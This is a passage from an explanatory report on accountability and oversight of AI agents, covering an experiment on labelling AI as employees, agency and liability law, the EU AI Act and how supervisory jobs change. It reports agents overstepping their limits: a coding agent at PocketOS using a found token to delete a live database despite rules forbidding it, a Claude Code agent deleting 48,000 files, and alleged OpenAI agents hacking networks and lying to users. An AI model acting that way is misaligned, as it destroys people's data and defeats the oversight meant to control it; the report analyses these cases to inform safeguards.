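The review score is an F1 score, which combines the share of planted errors a manager caught (*R*, for recall) with the share of the manager's flags that were real errors (*P*, for precision):

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

A manager's F1 score falls if they miss errors or flag things that are fine. For example, a manager who makes ten flags and finds seven of 20 errors has a recall of 35%, a precision of 70% and an F1 score of 47 out of 100. In organisations that list agents, the label lowered the F1 score by 16%. The share of errors caught fell by about 19%, from 37% to 30%.

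The requests for another reviewer are harder to interpret. When asking carried no penalty, nearly everyone asked. In a second version, managers who had caught fewer than half of the errors gained three reward tickets by asking, and those who had caught more than half lost three. Among managers in organisations that list agents, 72% asked for another reviewer with the AI-employee label, compared with 50% with the tool label.

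Kropp calls this "passing the buck", and a second review does take up a colleague's time. But managers who catch 30% of errors ought to want a second reviewer. Wiles and colleagues also measured how often managers' choices suited their performance, with weak reviewers asking for a second review and strong ones not asking. In organisations that list agents, such matches were about 17 percentage points more common with the AI-employee label, even though the managers who saw that label checked less well.

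For the accountability figures, managers divided 100% between themselves, their team, the AI system, the organisation's leaders and anyone else. Wiles suggests in The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) that managers check human subordinates closely because they feel answerable for them, but don't feel answerable for an AI employee.

The experiment only weakly supports this. In organisations that list agents, managers assigned themselves about 45% of the accountability for Alex's documents and 42% for ALEX-3's, a gap well within the margin of error. Yet their review scores were about 12 points higher for Alex. The split of the remaining accountability differed more clearly, with more going to the manager's team for Alex's documents and more to the AI system for ALEX-3's. Perhaps managers keep checking when they share responsibility with people they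 supervise and check less when they can assign it to software, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

### What a subgroup can show

If 23% of the 813 managers worked in organisations that list agents, the striking results rest on about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each label, so the estimates are rough. The label's effect on the review score differed between the two kinds of organisation by about eight points, with a 95% confidence interval from under one point to 16. The difference for requests has stronger statistical support and is significant at the 1% level. The difference for accountability assigned to oneself, the study's best-known idea, has the weakest support and is significant only at the 10% level.

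The researchers assigned labels at random, so they could fairly compare managers within the organisations that list agents. But they did not assign organisations to list agents, and those that do differ in other ways. For example, 31% of them have more than 10,000 employees, compared with 17% of the others, and 43% of their participants were below director level, compared with 30%. If junior managers are more inclined to trust whatever their company puts on a chart, seniority could explain part of the result.

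Wiles and colleagues tested whether daily AI use, working in the technology industry or company size produced the same pattern, and none did. They report no such test for seniority, so taking agents off the organisation chart might not make managers review more carefully. Asking managers how careful they are wouldn't settle the question either, since 66% in organisations that list agents said they review AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% elsewhere.

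The three stories differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group read that they had used the tool themselves, so they may have seen the documents as their own work, while ALEX-3's documents were someone else's. This can't fully explain the difference, because Alex's documents were also someone else's and managers reviewed them at least as well. But the researchers described Alex as a recent hire, which might make anyone read more closely, and gave no similar reason to doubt ALEX-3.

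It is also unclear whether the researchers planned this comparison in advance. The public part of their registration, Bedard's *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026), lists error detection and requests for review among the outcomes, but mentions neither perceived accountability nor organisational charts. The full analysis plan is not public. The draft divides managers in four ways, by charts, AI use, industry and company size. If none of these mattered and the tests were independent, at least one would still be significant at the 5% level about 19% of the time. The result for review requests is stronger, so chance is a less convincing explanation for it. The experiment justifies a larger one in organisations that list agents, but so far gives only weak support for a general rule about naming them.

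### Why the press reports 18%

Many readers will have seen a different number, 18% fewer errors caught when the work supposedly came from an AI employee. It comes from a Harvard Business Review article by three of the four researchers and a colleague. State of Brand's longer retelling of the article makes clear that the 18% concerns managers whose organisations list agents. O’Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, writes as though it applied to managers in general. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary by the consultancy where the three researchers and their colleague work, also gives 18% without mentioning the subgroup.

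The 18% probably refers to errors caught and the 16% to the F1 score. The match isn't exact, because the researchers' draft of March 2026, marked preliminary, implies a 19% fall in errors caught. On 1 July they released a newer version, subtitled *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*. It still puts the fall in error detection at about 16%, and still only among managers whose organisations list agents, according to *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026).

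Leaving out the subgroup matters far more than the difference between 16% and 18%. Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* applies the 16% and 44% to managers in general, for whom the experiment found no significant effect. Rogelberg reports that participants who read about an AI employee became more worried about losing their jobs, but in the March draft the label had no detectable effect on that worry. In the survey, managers whose leaders describe AI as a teammate did report more concern about their jobs, but this is a correlation, and workplaces where managers are worried may differ in many other ways.

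### Moral hazard

Moral hazard arises when someone takes less care because another person bears part of the loss and can't see how careful they were. A manager who approves an agent's work is in this position whether or not the agent has a name, and the workers in Huang and colleagues' model who delegate without checking are in it too.

How responsible the buyer feels can make the difference between checking and not checking. Suppose a wrong order costs the shop £1,000, the agent gets 8% of orders wrong, and a check catches 80% of errors. Each check then saves the shop £64 on average. If checking is as unwelcome to the buyer as losing £30, and the buyer feels answerable for a share *s* of the loss, the buyer will check only when

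64*s* > 30, or *s* > 47%.

In organisations that list agents, managers assigned themselves 51% of the accountability for an AI tool's documents and 42% for an AI employee's. A buyer who took 51% of the accountability would check the order, while one who took 42% would let it through. Survey answers don't correspond exactly to *s*, but the calculation shows how a nine-point difference could affect whether a buyer checks an order.

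AI adds to the problem by making careless work look careful. A tired clerk used to hand in a thin report, and the manager could see that something was wrong. In The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* (2026), Matthias Holweg and Thomas Davenport describe employees using AI to produce work that looks polished but contains mistakes or lacks substance. The clerk can now hand in a full report with headings and a chart without having read the sales figures, and the manager can no longer judge from its appearance how much care went into it.

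In a survey of 6,000 office workers by the software company Glean, 69% of AI users said they had passed on work they couldn't stand behind, according to Confluence (2026), a newsletter on AI and leadership. This figure includes people who merely couldn't have explained the work if asked, so the share who passed on work they believed was wrong may be much smaller.

Workers also have a reason to hide their use of AI. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments led by Samuel Meyers in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. They trusted it 68% of the time if the employee had not used AI and 24% of the time if the employee had. The supervisors weren't judging the report's quality, so even an employee who had checked an agent's work thoroughly would lose trust by disclosing that they had used one. If the employee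 hides the agent's use, the manager can't ask how anyone checked its work.

Employers can reduce moral hazard by monitoring how carefully people check an agent's work, for example with the planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. The org chart experiment was in effect a large audit of this kind. With the tool label, managers caught only 41% of the errors, which would alarm a company that assumed 80%. But an ordinary company couldn't use such an audit to find out whether naming its agent had made people careless, because it would need about 700 planted errors under each label to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share caught from 37% to 30%.

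### One named owner for each agent

Wiles and colleagues recommend that companies make a person explicitly accountable for each agent's work and set minimum standards for reviewing important decisions. In Dunham's article, Wiles says, "Every agent is owned by a person." Korn Ferry passes on similar advice.

Naming an owner gives people somebody to ask when 400 surplus coats arrive. An owner who expects that question also has more reason to open the sales table beforehand, so the arrangement addresses both the wedge and the moral hazard. It takes little effort and stops the buyer, the technician and the director from each assuming that another is keeping watch.

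Nobody has yet shown that giving an agent an owner works, however. The experiment didn't compare agents that had an owner with agents that had none. Its participants were already close to being owners, since ALEX-3 reported to them and they signed off the documents. Even so, those in organisations that list agents assigned about 27% of the accountability to the AI system. The researchers hadn't told participants that they would face consequences for missing errors, as a real employer could. Naming an owner on a chart may therefore have little effect until that person knows what will happen to them if the agent gets something wrong.

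An owner may also get blamed for things they couldn't control. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* (2026) observes that companies have put named executives in charge of AI, and that naming them "does less than you might think". If a manager tells an agent only what to achieve, the agent makes all the decisions about how to achieve it. The owner then has formal authority but very little real authority, a position that scholars of automation call a "moral crumple zone".

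*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) describes the opposite tendency to the one in the org chart experiment. Pairing an employee with AI can lead other people to see the employee as the main person responsible, even when that is unwarranted. Both findings can hold if people judge themselves more gently than others judge them. A manager might then feel that a mistake was ALEX-3's, review the work lightly, and discover afterwards that everyone else considers it the manager's fault.

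Whether ownership is fair depends a good deal on the workload. Suppose the shop makes its buyer the owner of an agent that places 600 orders a month and gets 10% of them wrong. Checking an order takes an hour and catches 80% of errors, and the director allows 80 hours a month for checking. If the buyer picks 80 orders at random, about eight will be wrong and the buyer will miss one or two of those. About 52 more wrong orders will go out because the buyer had no time to open them.

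The buyer can reasonably answer for the one or two, and for how they chose which orders to check. The director should answer for the 52, because the director set the number of orders and the hours. If the shop blames the buyer for all of them, the buyer can't catch any more errors than before and has a strong reason to hide the ones they learn about. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility* recommends making clear who can override the AI system and how to escalate a problem, and giving staff a safe way to report near misses.

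The shop could also let the buyer pause the agent or limit how much it orders. A buyer who can cut it back to 80 orders a month but lets it place 600 has to explain why they allowed the other 520.

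## Legal and professional accountability for what agents do

A director can decide who answers for an agent within one company, but when several companies have each supplied part of the agent, nobody can decide for all of them. PocketOS, a small firm that provides booking and payment software to car rental companies, ran into this problem in April 2026.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On Friday 24 April, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database that PocketOS's customers relied on, along with its backups. The firm's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when some login details didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

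To do that, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that works as a password for software. It found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete data. The deletion took nine seconds.

The next morning, car rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On Sunday, Railway restored the missing data from further copies it had kept off-site, within 30 minutes of its chief executive speaking to Crane, Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

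Four parties could have prevented the deletion or made it harmless.

| Party | What it controlled | What could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Which files and tokens the agent could reach | A narrower token, or a recent backup with another company |
| Cursor | Which commands the agent could run without asking | A block on deletions that no person had approved |
| Anthropic | How the model tends to behave when it is unsure | Training that makes it ask instead of guessing |
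| Railway | What each token allowed, and how fast deletions took effect | A delay before anything disappeared for good |

Crane blames Cursor and Railway most. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and PocketOS's own project rules also forbade them, but Crane points out that such rules are only text the model is supposed to follow. Crane also complains that Railway's tokens all had unlimited power. Railway's Abdelwahab disputes this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway did offer tokens limited to one project or one environment, such as the test copy, although Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious. A token limited to the test copy would probably have kept the agent away from the live data.

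Railway had the easiest remedy. Anyone who deleted a volume through its website already had 48 hours to change their mind, while a deletion requested by software took effect immediately. Many firms automate deletions on purpose, so Railway couldn't tell whether a request from software was a mistake, but a delay lets customers reverse mistakes without Railway having to identify them. After the incident Railway extended the 48 hours to requests from software, which protects all its customers, whereas Crane could only have protected PocketOS.

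Railway's chief executive nevertheless described the cause as a "rogue customer AI" that somebody had given a token with full permissions. But Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, posted before the incident, had blamed accidental deletions on the tools rather than the people who use them. By that standard, Railway bore much of the responsibility.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane calls this list a confession. A model can write a plausible account of its conduct whether or not the account is true, so the list is better evidence of what the rules were than of why the agent broke them. Crane could get nothing else from the agent, which had no money to compensate a car rental company.

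### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Courts faced a simpler version of this problem before agents were common. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for a refund. The airline refused because its policy didn't allow claims after travel.

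In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held the airline responsible for the information the chatbot gave because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

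Moffatt won a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, a lack of reasonable care in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Air Canada pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the website over another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, which interest and fees brought to C$812.02.

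Business Law Today notes that a tribunal, not a court, decided the Air Canada chatbot case. The lawyer Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. The tribunal found that Air Canada itself had been careless. It did not hold that a company answers for every mistake its chatbot makes, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won.

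The size of the gap depends on what counts as reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. In the stock-ordering example, an error costs £1,000. If the agent gets 10% of orders wrong, a £30 check prevents £80 of harm on average, so skipping it is negligent. Hand's test counts everyone's losses, so the shop can't defend itself by showing that suppliers or customers bear most of them.

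If the agent gets only 2% of orders wrong, each check prevents an average of £16 of harm, and the shop may reasonably skip it. Under a pure negligence rule, the people harmed by the two faulty orders in every 100 would then bear the £2,000 loss themselves. Under strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, the shop would pay. As agents improve, more of the remaining harm will come from companies that were careful enough, so it will matter more whether the law makes companies liable only when they were careless.

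Later litigation has also reached companies that supply AI to others. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that a rejected job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens applications for employers. The judge accepted that Workday could count as the employers' agent because the employers had allegedly handed part of their hiring to Workday. The legal agent was the company, which has assets, not its software. The ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

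### Where the law of agency fits

The law of agency covers people who act on someone else's behalf, so it seems well suited to AI agents. It works well for deciding what a principal owes to outsiders. Suppose the clothes shop limits refunds to £200 and its AI agent promises a customer £350. If a clerk had made that promise, the shop would normally have to honour it, provided the shop had led customers to believe that clerks could settle refunds. This rule, called apparent authority, protects customers from internal limits they can't see, and customers dealing with an AI agent need the same protection.

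Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by most US states, programs can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed its terms.

The fit is much worse between the principal and the agent. A human agent agrees to act for the principal and owes it obedience and loyalty. The shop can sack a clerk who breaks the £200 limit or, in principle, sue for the difference. A customer the clerk cheats can sue both the clerk and the shop. None of this works on an AI agent, which has no assets to lose and no career to protect. This creates the same accountability wedge that Wiles and colleagues found in offices. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, therefore classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

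Legislators could make an agent a legal person, as companies are, and require its owner to give it assets to pay claims. But limited liability would then protect the owner. If the shop put £10,000 into its refund agent and the agent drove away customers worth £680,000, anyone with a claim against the agent could recover at most £10,000. The shop would also have less reason to supervise the agent. Treating the agent as the shop's instrument exposes all the shop's assets to claims.

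The companies involved would still have to divide the liability among themselves. A car rental firm that lost bookings would naturally seek compensation from PocketOS, which sold it the service, as Moffatt did from the airline. PocketOS would then have to try to recover its losses from Cursor, Anthropic or Railway, and the amount would probably depend on its contracts with them. Software companies commonly limit their liability in such contracts, so a small firm can be left with losses that a supplier could have prevented more cheaply.

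### The oversight duties in the EU's AI Act

No one asked whether Air Canada had supervised its chatbot until Moffatt had lost money. The EU's AI Act instead requires human oversight in advance, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those that rank job applicants or assess people's credit. The Act divides the work of oversight between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it.

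Providers have to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what those people must be able to do. Suppose the clothes shop uses such a system to choose between job applicants.

| What overseers must be able to do | Example at the shop |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Noticing that it rejects everybody with a career break |
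| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output | Reading some applications before seeing their scores |
| Interpret its output correctly | Knowing that a score of 80 doesn't mean an 80% chance of success |
| Decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output | Interviewing somebody it ranked last |
| Intervene or stop it, so that it halts safely | Pausing it before it sends the rejection letters |

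What overseers need depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. For systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. The preamble, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, adds that systems should, where appropriate, have built-in operational constraints that they cannot override. PocketOS's agent instead had written rules, which it overrode.

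The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. If stock ordering were high-risk, a director who allows a buyer 80 hours to check 600 orders would struggle to meet that standard. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell staff before using it at work. If they have reason to think the system poses a serious enough risk, they must stop using it and inform the authorities.

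These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, and came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

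One reason for the delay was that the standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies could follow to show compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that these bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

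Firms may underestimate what the duties involve. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked to document human oversight point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. A chart shows who has formal authority, but not whether that person understands the system or has time to watch it.

The refund agent and PocketOS's coding agent would probably fall outside these rules, because neither performs a task on the high-risk list. The Act classifies systems mainly by what people use them for, but the damage at PocketOS came from what the agent could access.

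### Eight states against OpenAI

In the United States, some states are trying to hold an AI developer legally responsible for what its system does. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that ChatGPT has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT operates. Some also ask for limits on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values.

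Most of these allegations concern a chatbot, but the states also accuse OpenAI of creating agents that hacked other companies, lied to users and wrote themselves new instructions, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). In July 2026, an experimental OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to several computer networks and spent days hacking Hugging Face, another AI company. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced that 15 states had demanded an explanation, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena three weeks later.

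The Hugging Face hack is a simpler case than PocketOS because OpenAI was both the developer and the principal, with no shop or coding tool in between to share the blame. But the states are suing under consumer protection laws, which concern unfair or deceptive business practices. Those laws fit the claim that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety testing better than they fit the hack, since Hugging Face was not a customer that OpenAI had misled into taking the risk.

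Florida's earlier suit against OpenAI, dated 1 June 2026, also relies on negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). It names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and five corporate entities as defendants, and seeks up to $10,000 for each violation. To succeed on strict liability, Florida wouldn't have to prove that OpenAI had been careless.

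OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children and keeps improving them, and that a review of its misaligned models found nothing close to the July incident. The parties also disagree about how much harm is tolerable. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted Altman as believing that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Bird answered that the attorneys general refuse to accept that. Negligence law does accept some harm, when preventing it would cost more than the harm itself.

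The developer can change the model for everybody, which is a reason to make it pay for losses, but it can't see most of what its customers do with the model. Anthropic had no way to know that a PocketOS file contained a token with unrestricted permissions. If developers had to pay for every such loss, they would have to charge careful customers for the mistakes of careless ones, or stop agents from doing anything risky.

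### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the public and the courts can also blame a human operator who had little control over what happened. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares this operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on operators who had been working with misleading instruments.

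A later case came close to this pattern. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the car's safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber for switching off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests and doing too little to make sure its operators paid attention.

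People who use coding agents are already blamed in a similar way. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that in September 2026 a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, and that commenters on Reddit blamed the user. They may have been right about that user, but routinely blaming users gives toolmakers and hosting providers less reason to add safeguards like Railway's 48-hour delay.

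Ben Green, who studies public policy and technology, argues that laws requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared 41 policies with research on how people work with algorithms. He found that people mostly couldn't provide the oversight the policies required. They often followed bad advice from algorithms, and they also overrode good advice. Green concludes that such policies create a false sense of security. A government can adopt a flawed algorithm because an official will supervise it, and then blame the official when the algorithm fails.

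Article 14 is open to part of this criticism. It requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but knowing about a bias doesn't prevent it, just as a tired buyer who knows about approval fatigue can still stop paying attention. Green would put the burden on the institution by requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public would then review the plan.

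Defenders of oversight duties can answer that the EU's rules apply to companies. If a deployer appoints an overseer without the time or authority to intervene, the deployer has broken Article 26, which gives the overseer a defence. In Moffatt's case, too, no airline employee was required to pay. This answer is good in principle, but its strength in practice depends on whether regulators can tell real oversight from nominal oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses that problem, and the standards that might help regulators don't exist yet.

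Another reply is that the AI Act combines human oversight with requirements for risk management, accuracy, record keeping and cybersecurity, and oversight deals with the risks that remain. Green's evidence also comes largely from officials reading an algorithm's recommendations, whereas someone supervising an agent can limit its budget or access in advance, which requires no vigilance. But then whoever sets up the system makes the most useful decisions, and a law that concentrates on the person monitoring it will miss those decisions.

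### Explaining your own paper

Theoretical computer scientists have tightened accountability in their field without new laws. AI systems can now write proofs of important results, so a researcher can submit a paper without understanding it. In response, STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, adopted experimental rules for its 2027 meeting, which its programme committee describes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026). Each submission must include a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may submit at most five papers, and the submissions are public and carry their names. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

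The video is useful even when a computer has confirmed that a formal proof is correct, because other researchers need somebody who can explain why the proof works and answer for any mistake in how the paper presents it. The rule is also fairer than much of the blame that falls on an agent's owner, because authors decide whether to submit, and they can study a proof they don't understand or leave it out. The shop's buyer can't refuse responsibility for the 600 orders.

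The rules haven't kept submissions down. STOC's public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026, compared with about 800 for each of the previous two meetings. Recording a talk takes far less work than a proof used to. An author could rehearse a script that an AI model wrote, though answers to live questions are harder to fake. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes a proposal by a group of theory faculty that hiring committees should test how well candidates understand their papers. Committees would consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, along with any earlier ones, so that candidates gain nothing by producing more papers than they can explain.

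### A British proposal on human control

Governments are now discussing a much broader commitment. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

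A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated British AI law in September, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first. Developers operate across borders, and a country that acts alone may worry about driving them away. However, someone in Moffatt's position can't sue under international principles until a country puts them into law.

The proposal also doesn't specify what keeping control would require. Crane had the right to stop PocketOS's agent, but would have had only nine seconds to do so. If the compact requires only a person with the right to intervene, PocketOS already met it. A stricter version would require that this person be able to find out about a mistake in time to reverse it, which Railway's 48-hour delay now makes possible.

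## How jobs change when agents do the execution

Rules that keep a person in control of an agent also create work for that person. Once agents handle the clothes shop's refunds and stock orders, the clerk and the buyer spend their days reviewing what the agents did, settling the cases the agents pass on and deciding what the agents should do next. This work may be better or worse than what they did before.

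### From doing a task to supervising it

Armstrong and Shah studied this change mostly outside the software industry. Between 2023 and 2025, their MIT group interviewed people at more than 20 companies in healthcare and life sciences, retail, manufacturing, and finance, insurance and real estate. It also met with more than 50 organisations. Most were large, long-established firms. The interviewees were often managers, not the people whose jobs had changed, so the study is a better guide to what firms wanted from AI than to how the new work feels.

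Most of the firms' uses of generative AI, which produces text or code on request, addressed one of three problems.

| Problem | What slows people down | What the AI does | What the person then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | A pile of nearly routine tasks that still need some skill | Drafts replies to patients' messages | Edits and sends them |
| Cafeteria | The answers are in colleagues' heads, so someone has to find each expert, perhaps in the cafeteria | Predicts from old documents what the experts would say | Checks the answers and fits them together |
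| Learning curve | Newcomers take years to master a complex field | Answers an insurance inspector's questions from the manuals | Judges whether the answer suits this property |

During the pandemic, patients began sending doctors at the hospital group Mass General Brigham far more messages, and doctors were finishing their paperwork at home in what they called "pajama time". The group tried an AI tool that drafts replies, so that doctors edit messages instead of writing them. A second tool turns the recording of a visit into a medical note. The group had previously tried sending such recordings to an office abroad, where medical professionals wrote the notes and doctors approved them. The AI tool took over the office's work, and doctors continued to review the drafts.

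Applying for approval of a new drug after a clinical trial once took up to 12 months. The industry has cut that to about six, and the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb hoped to reach three or four with a tool that drafts parts of the application from internal documents. Early versions failed, and the company nearly shelved the project before repeated two-week rounds of improvement made the tool usable. The person in charge of the application no longer has to chase colleagues, but still has to know what a good answer to a regulator looks like.

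Having to chase colleagues for help has some benefits, though. One financial firm told the researchers that its teams seemed to collaborate less as they used more AI. A job that once required help from six people can become one person checking a draft alone.

The companies began to discuss agents only near the end of the study. Armstrong and Shah see agents as a modest step beyond robotic process automation, in which software repeats a fixed series of clicks and a person handles the exceptions. Agents can also do tasks whose steps nobody can write down beforehand. Armstrong and Shah expect this to demand more of supervisors, and they found no sign that people would stop being involved in most tasks.

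The finding that people stay involved in most tasks may already be out of date, because it is based only on early agents in firms that change slowly. The claim that agents demand more of supervisors is easier to defend, because somebody has to judge an agent's plan as well as its result.

### Good and bad supervisory jobs

Supervising machines can be a very good job. Armstrong and Shah point to the operators of nuclear plants and aerospace systems, whose work is intense but interesting and well paid. People who tend automated machines in factories often earn less, and employers find those jobs harder to fill. Armstrong and Shah expect AI to create a similar range of jobs. Reading generated text for mistakes all day is tedious, while working out why a system has gone wrong takes more skill and is more engaging.

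The same refund agent could create either kind of job. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 requests a month, 500 of them unusual. If the manager requires a person to approve every refund, and each approval takes one minute, the approvals take 167 hours a month, which is a full-time job. If the agent instead settles the ordinary requests alone and passes on the 500 unusual ones, which take half an hour each, staff spend 250 hours a month tracing lost parcels, calming angry customers and finding gaps in the refund policy.

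The second job uses more of a person's judgement, but it may also be more draining, because the dull requests about broken zips gave the clerk a rest between difficult customers. Before the shop had an agent, the 9,500 ordinary requests took ten minutes each, or 1,583 hours in total. The unusual ones took up only 14% of the staff's time then, and now they take up all of it.

### What people do when they supervise coding agents

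Programmers have handed over more of their work to agents than most people, so they give the most detailed picture of how jobs change. Anthropic found that Claude Code users make most of the planning decisions and few of the execution decisions. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) studied what developers do around those decisions. They watched 19 experienced developers work for about 40 minutes on tasks from their own projects, using their usual agents and thinking aloud. Each developer then drew a diagram of how they supervise their agents.

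The researchers compared the diagrams with five stages the engineer Thomas Sheridan had described for supervising autopilots and industrial robots: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. They ended up with seven stages and then looked for these in Reddit discussions from May to August 2026, starting with 30 threads in which they marked 1,114 passages.

| Stage | What the developer does | Passages on Reddit |
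|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, the limits and the test of success | 204 |
| Monitor | Watches the agent's reasoning and changes as it works | 73 |
| Wait | Leaves it running and does something else | 74 |
| Review | Compares the finished work with what they wanted | 366 |
| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | 127 |
| Manual fix | Makes the correction by hand | 40 |
| Update assets | Writes lessons into files or checks that guide later work | 230 |

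In Sheridan's stages, the operator of an industrial robot first makes a plan and then translates it into commands. An agent can act on the plan itself, so planning and the first round of teaching have merged. Reviewing has become separate from monitoring because an agent fills gaps in the plan with its own guesses, which the developer may notice only in the finished work. Waiting is also a separate stage, which one developer spends watching YouTube and others spend instructing another agent.

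Park and colleagues analysed 102 threads with 12,912 comments. Developers wrote about three demands that run through several stages. They have to keep the agent to what they intended, since it may add features nobody asked for. They have to enforce quality standards, because code that works can still be repetitive or hard to maintain. They also have to keep understanding a system they no longer write, and for that reason one developer still occasionally rewrites a risky piece of code by hand.

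Many of them try to reduce the need for supervision. They write longer plans that list which files the agent may change and what counts as finished. Some have one agent check another's work before looking at it themselves, often using a model from a different company because it may miss different errors. When they give the same correction twice, they turn it into an automatic check, such as a test that runs after every edit.

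Planning and updating assets together account for 434 of the passages, and monitoring accounts for 73. A good supervisor of coding agents may therefore spend little time watching them. However, the counts show how often people write about each activity, not how much time they spend on it, and the researchers chose the threads with the most material about supervision. The 19 developers also saw Sheridan's stages before drawing their diagrams, which may have influenced what they drew. The study does not establish whether longer plans reduce the need for correction later.

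### Anthropic's own staff in 2025 and 2026

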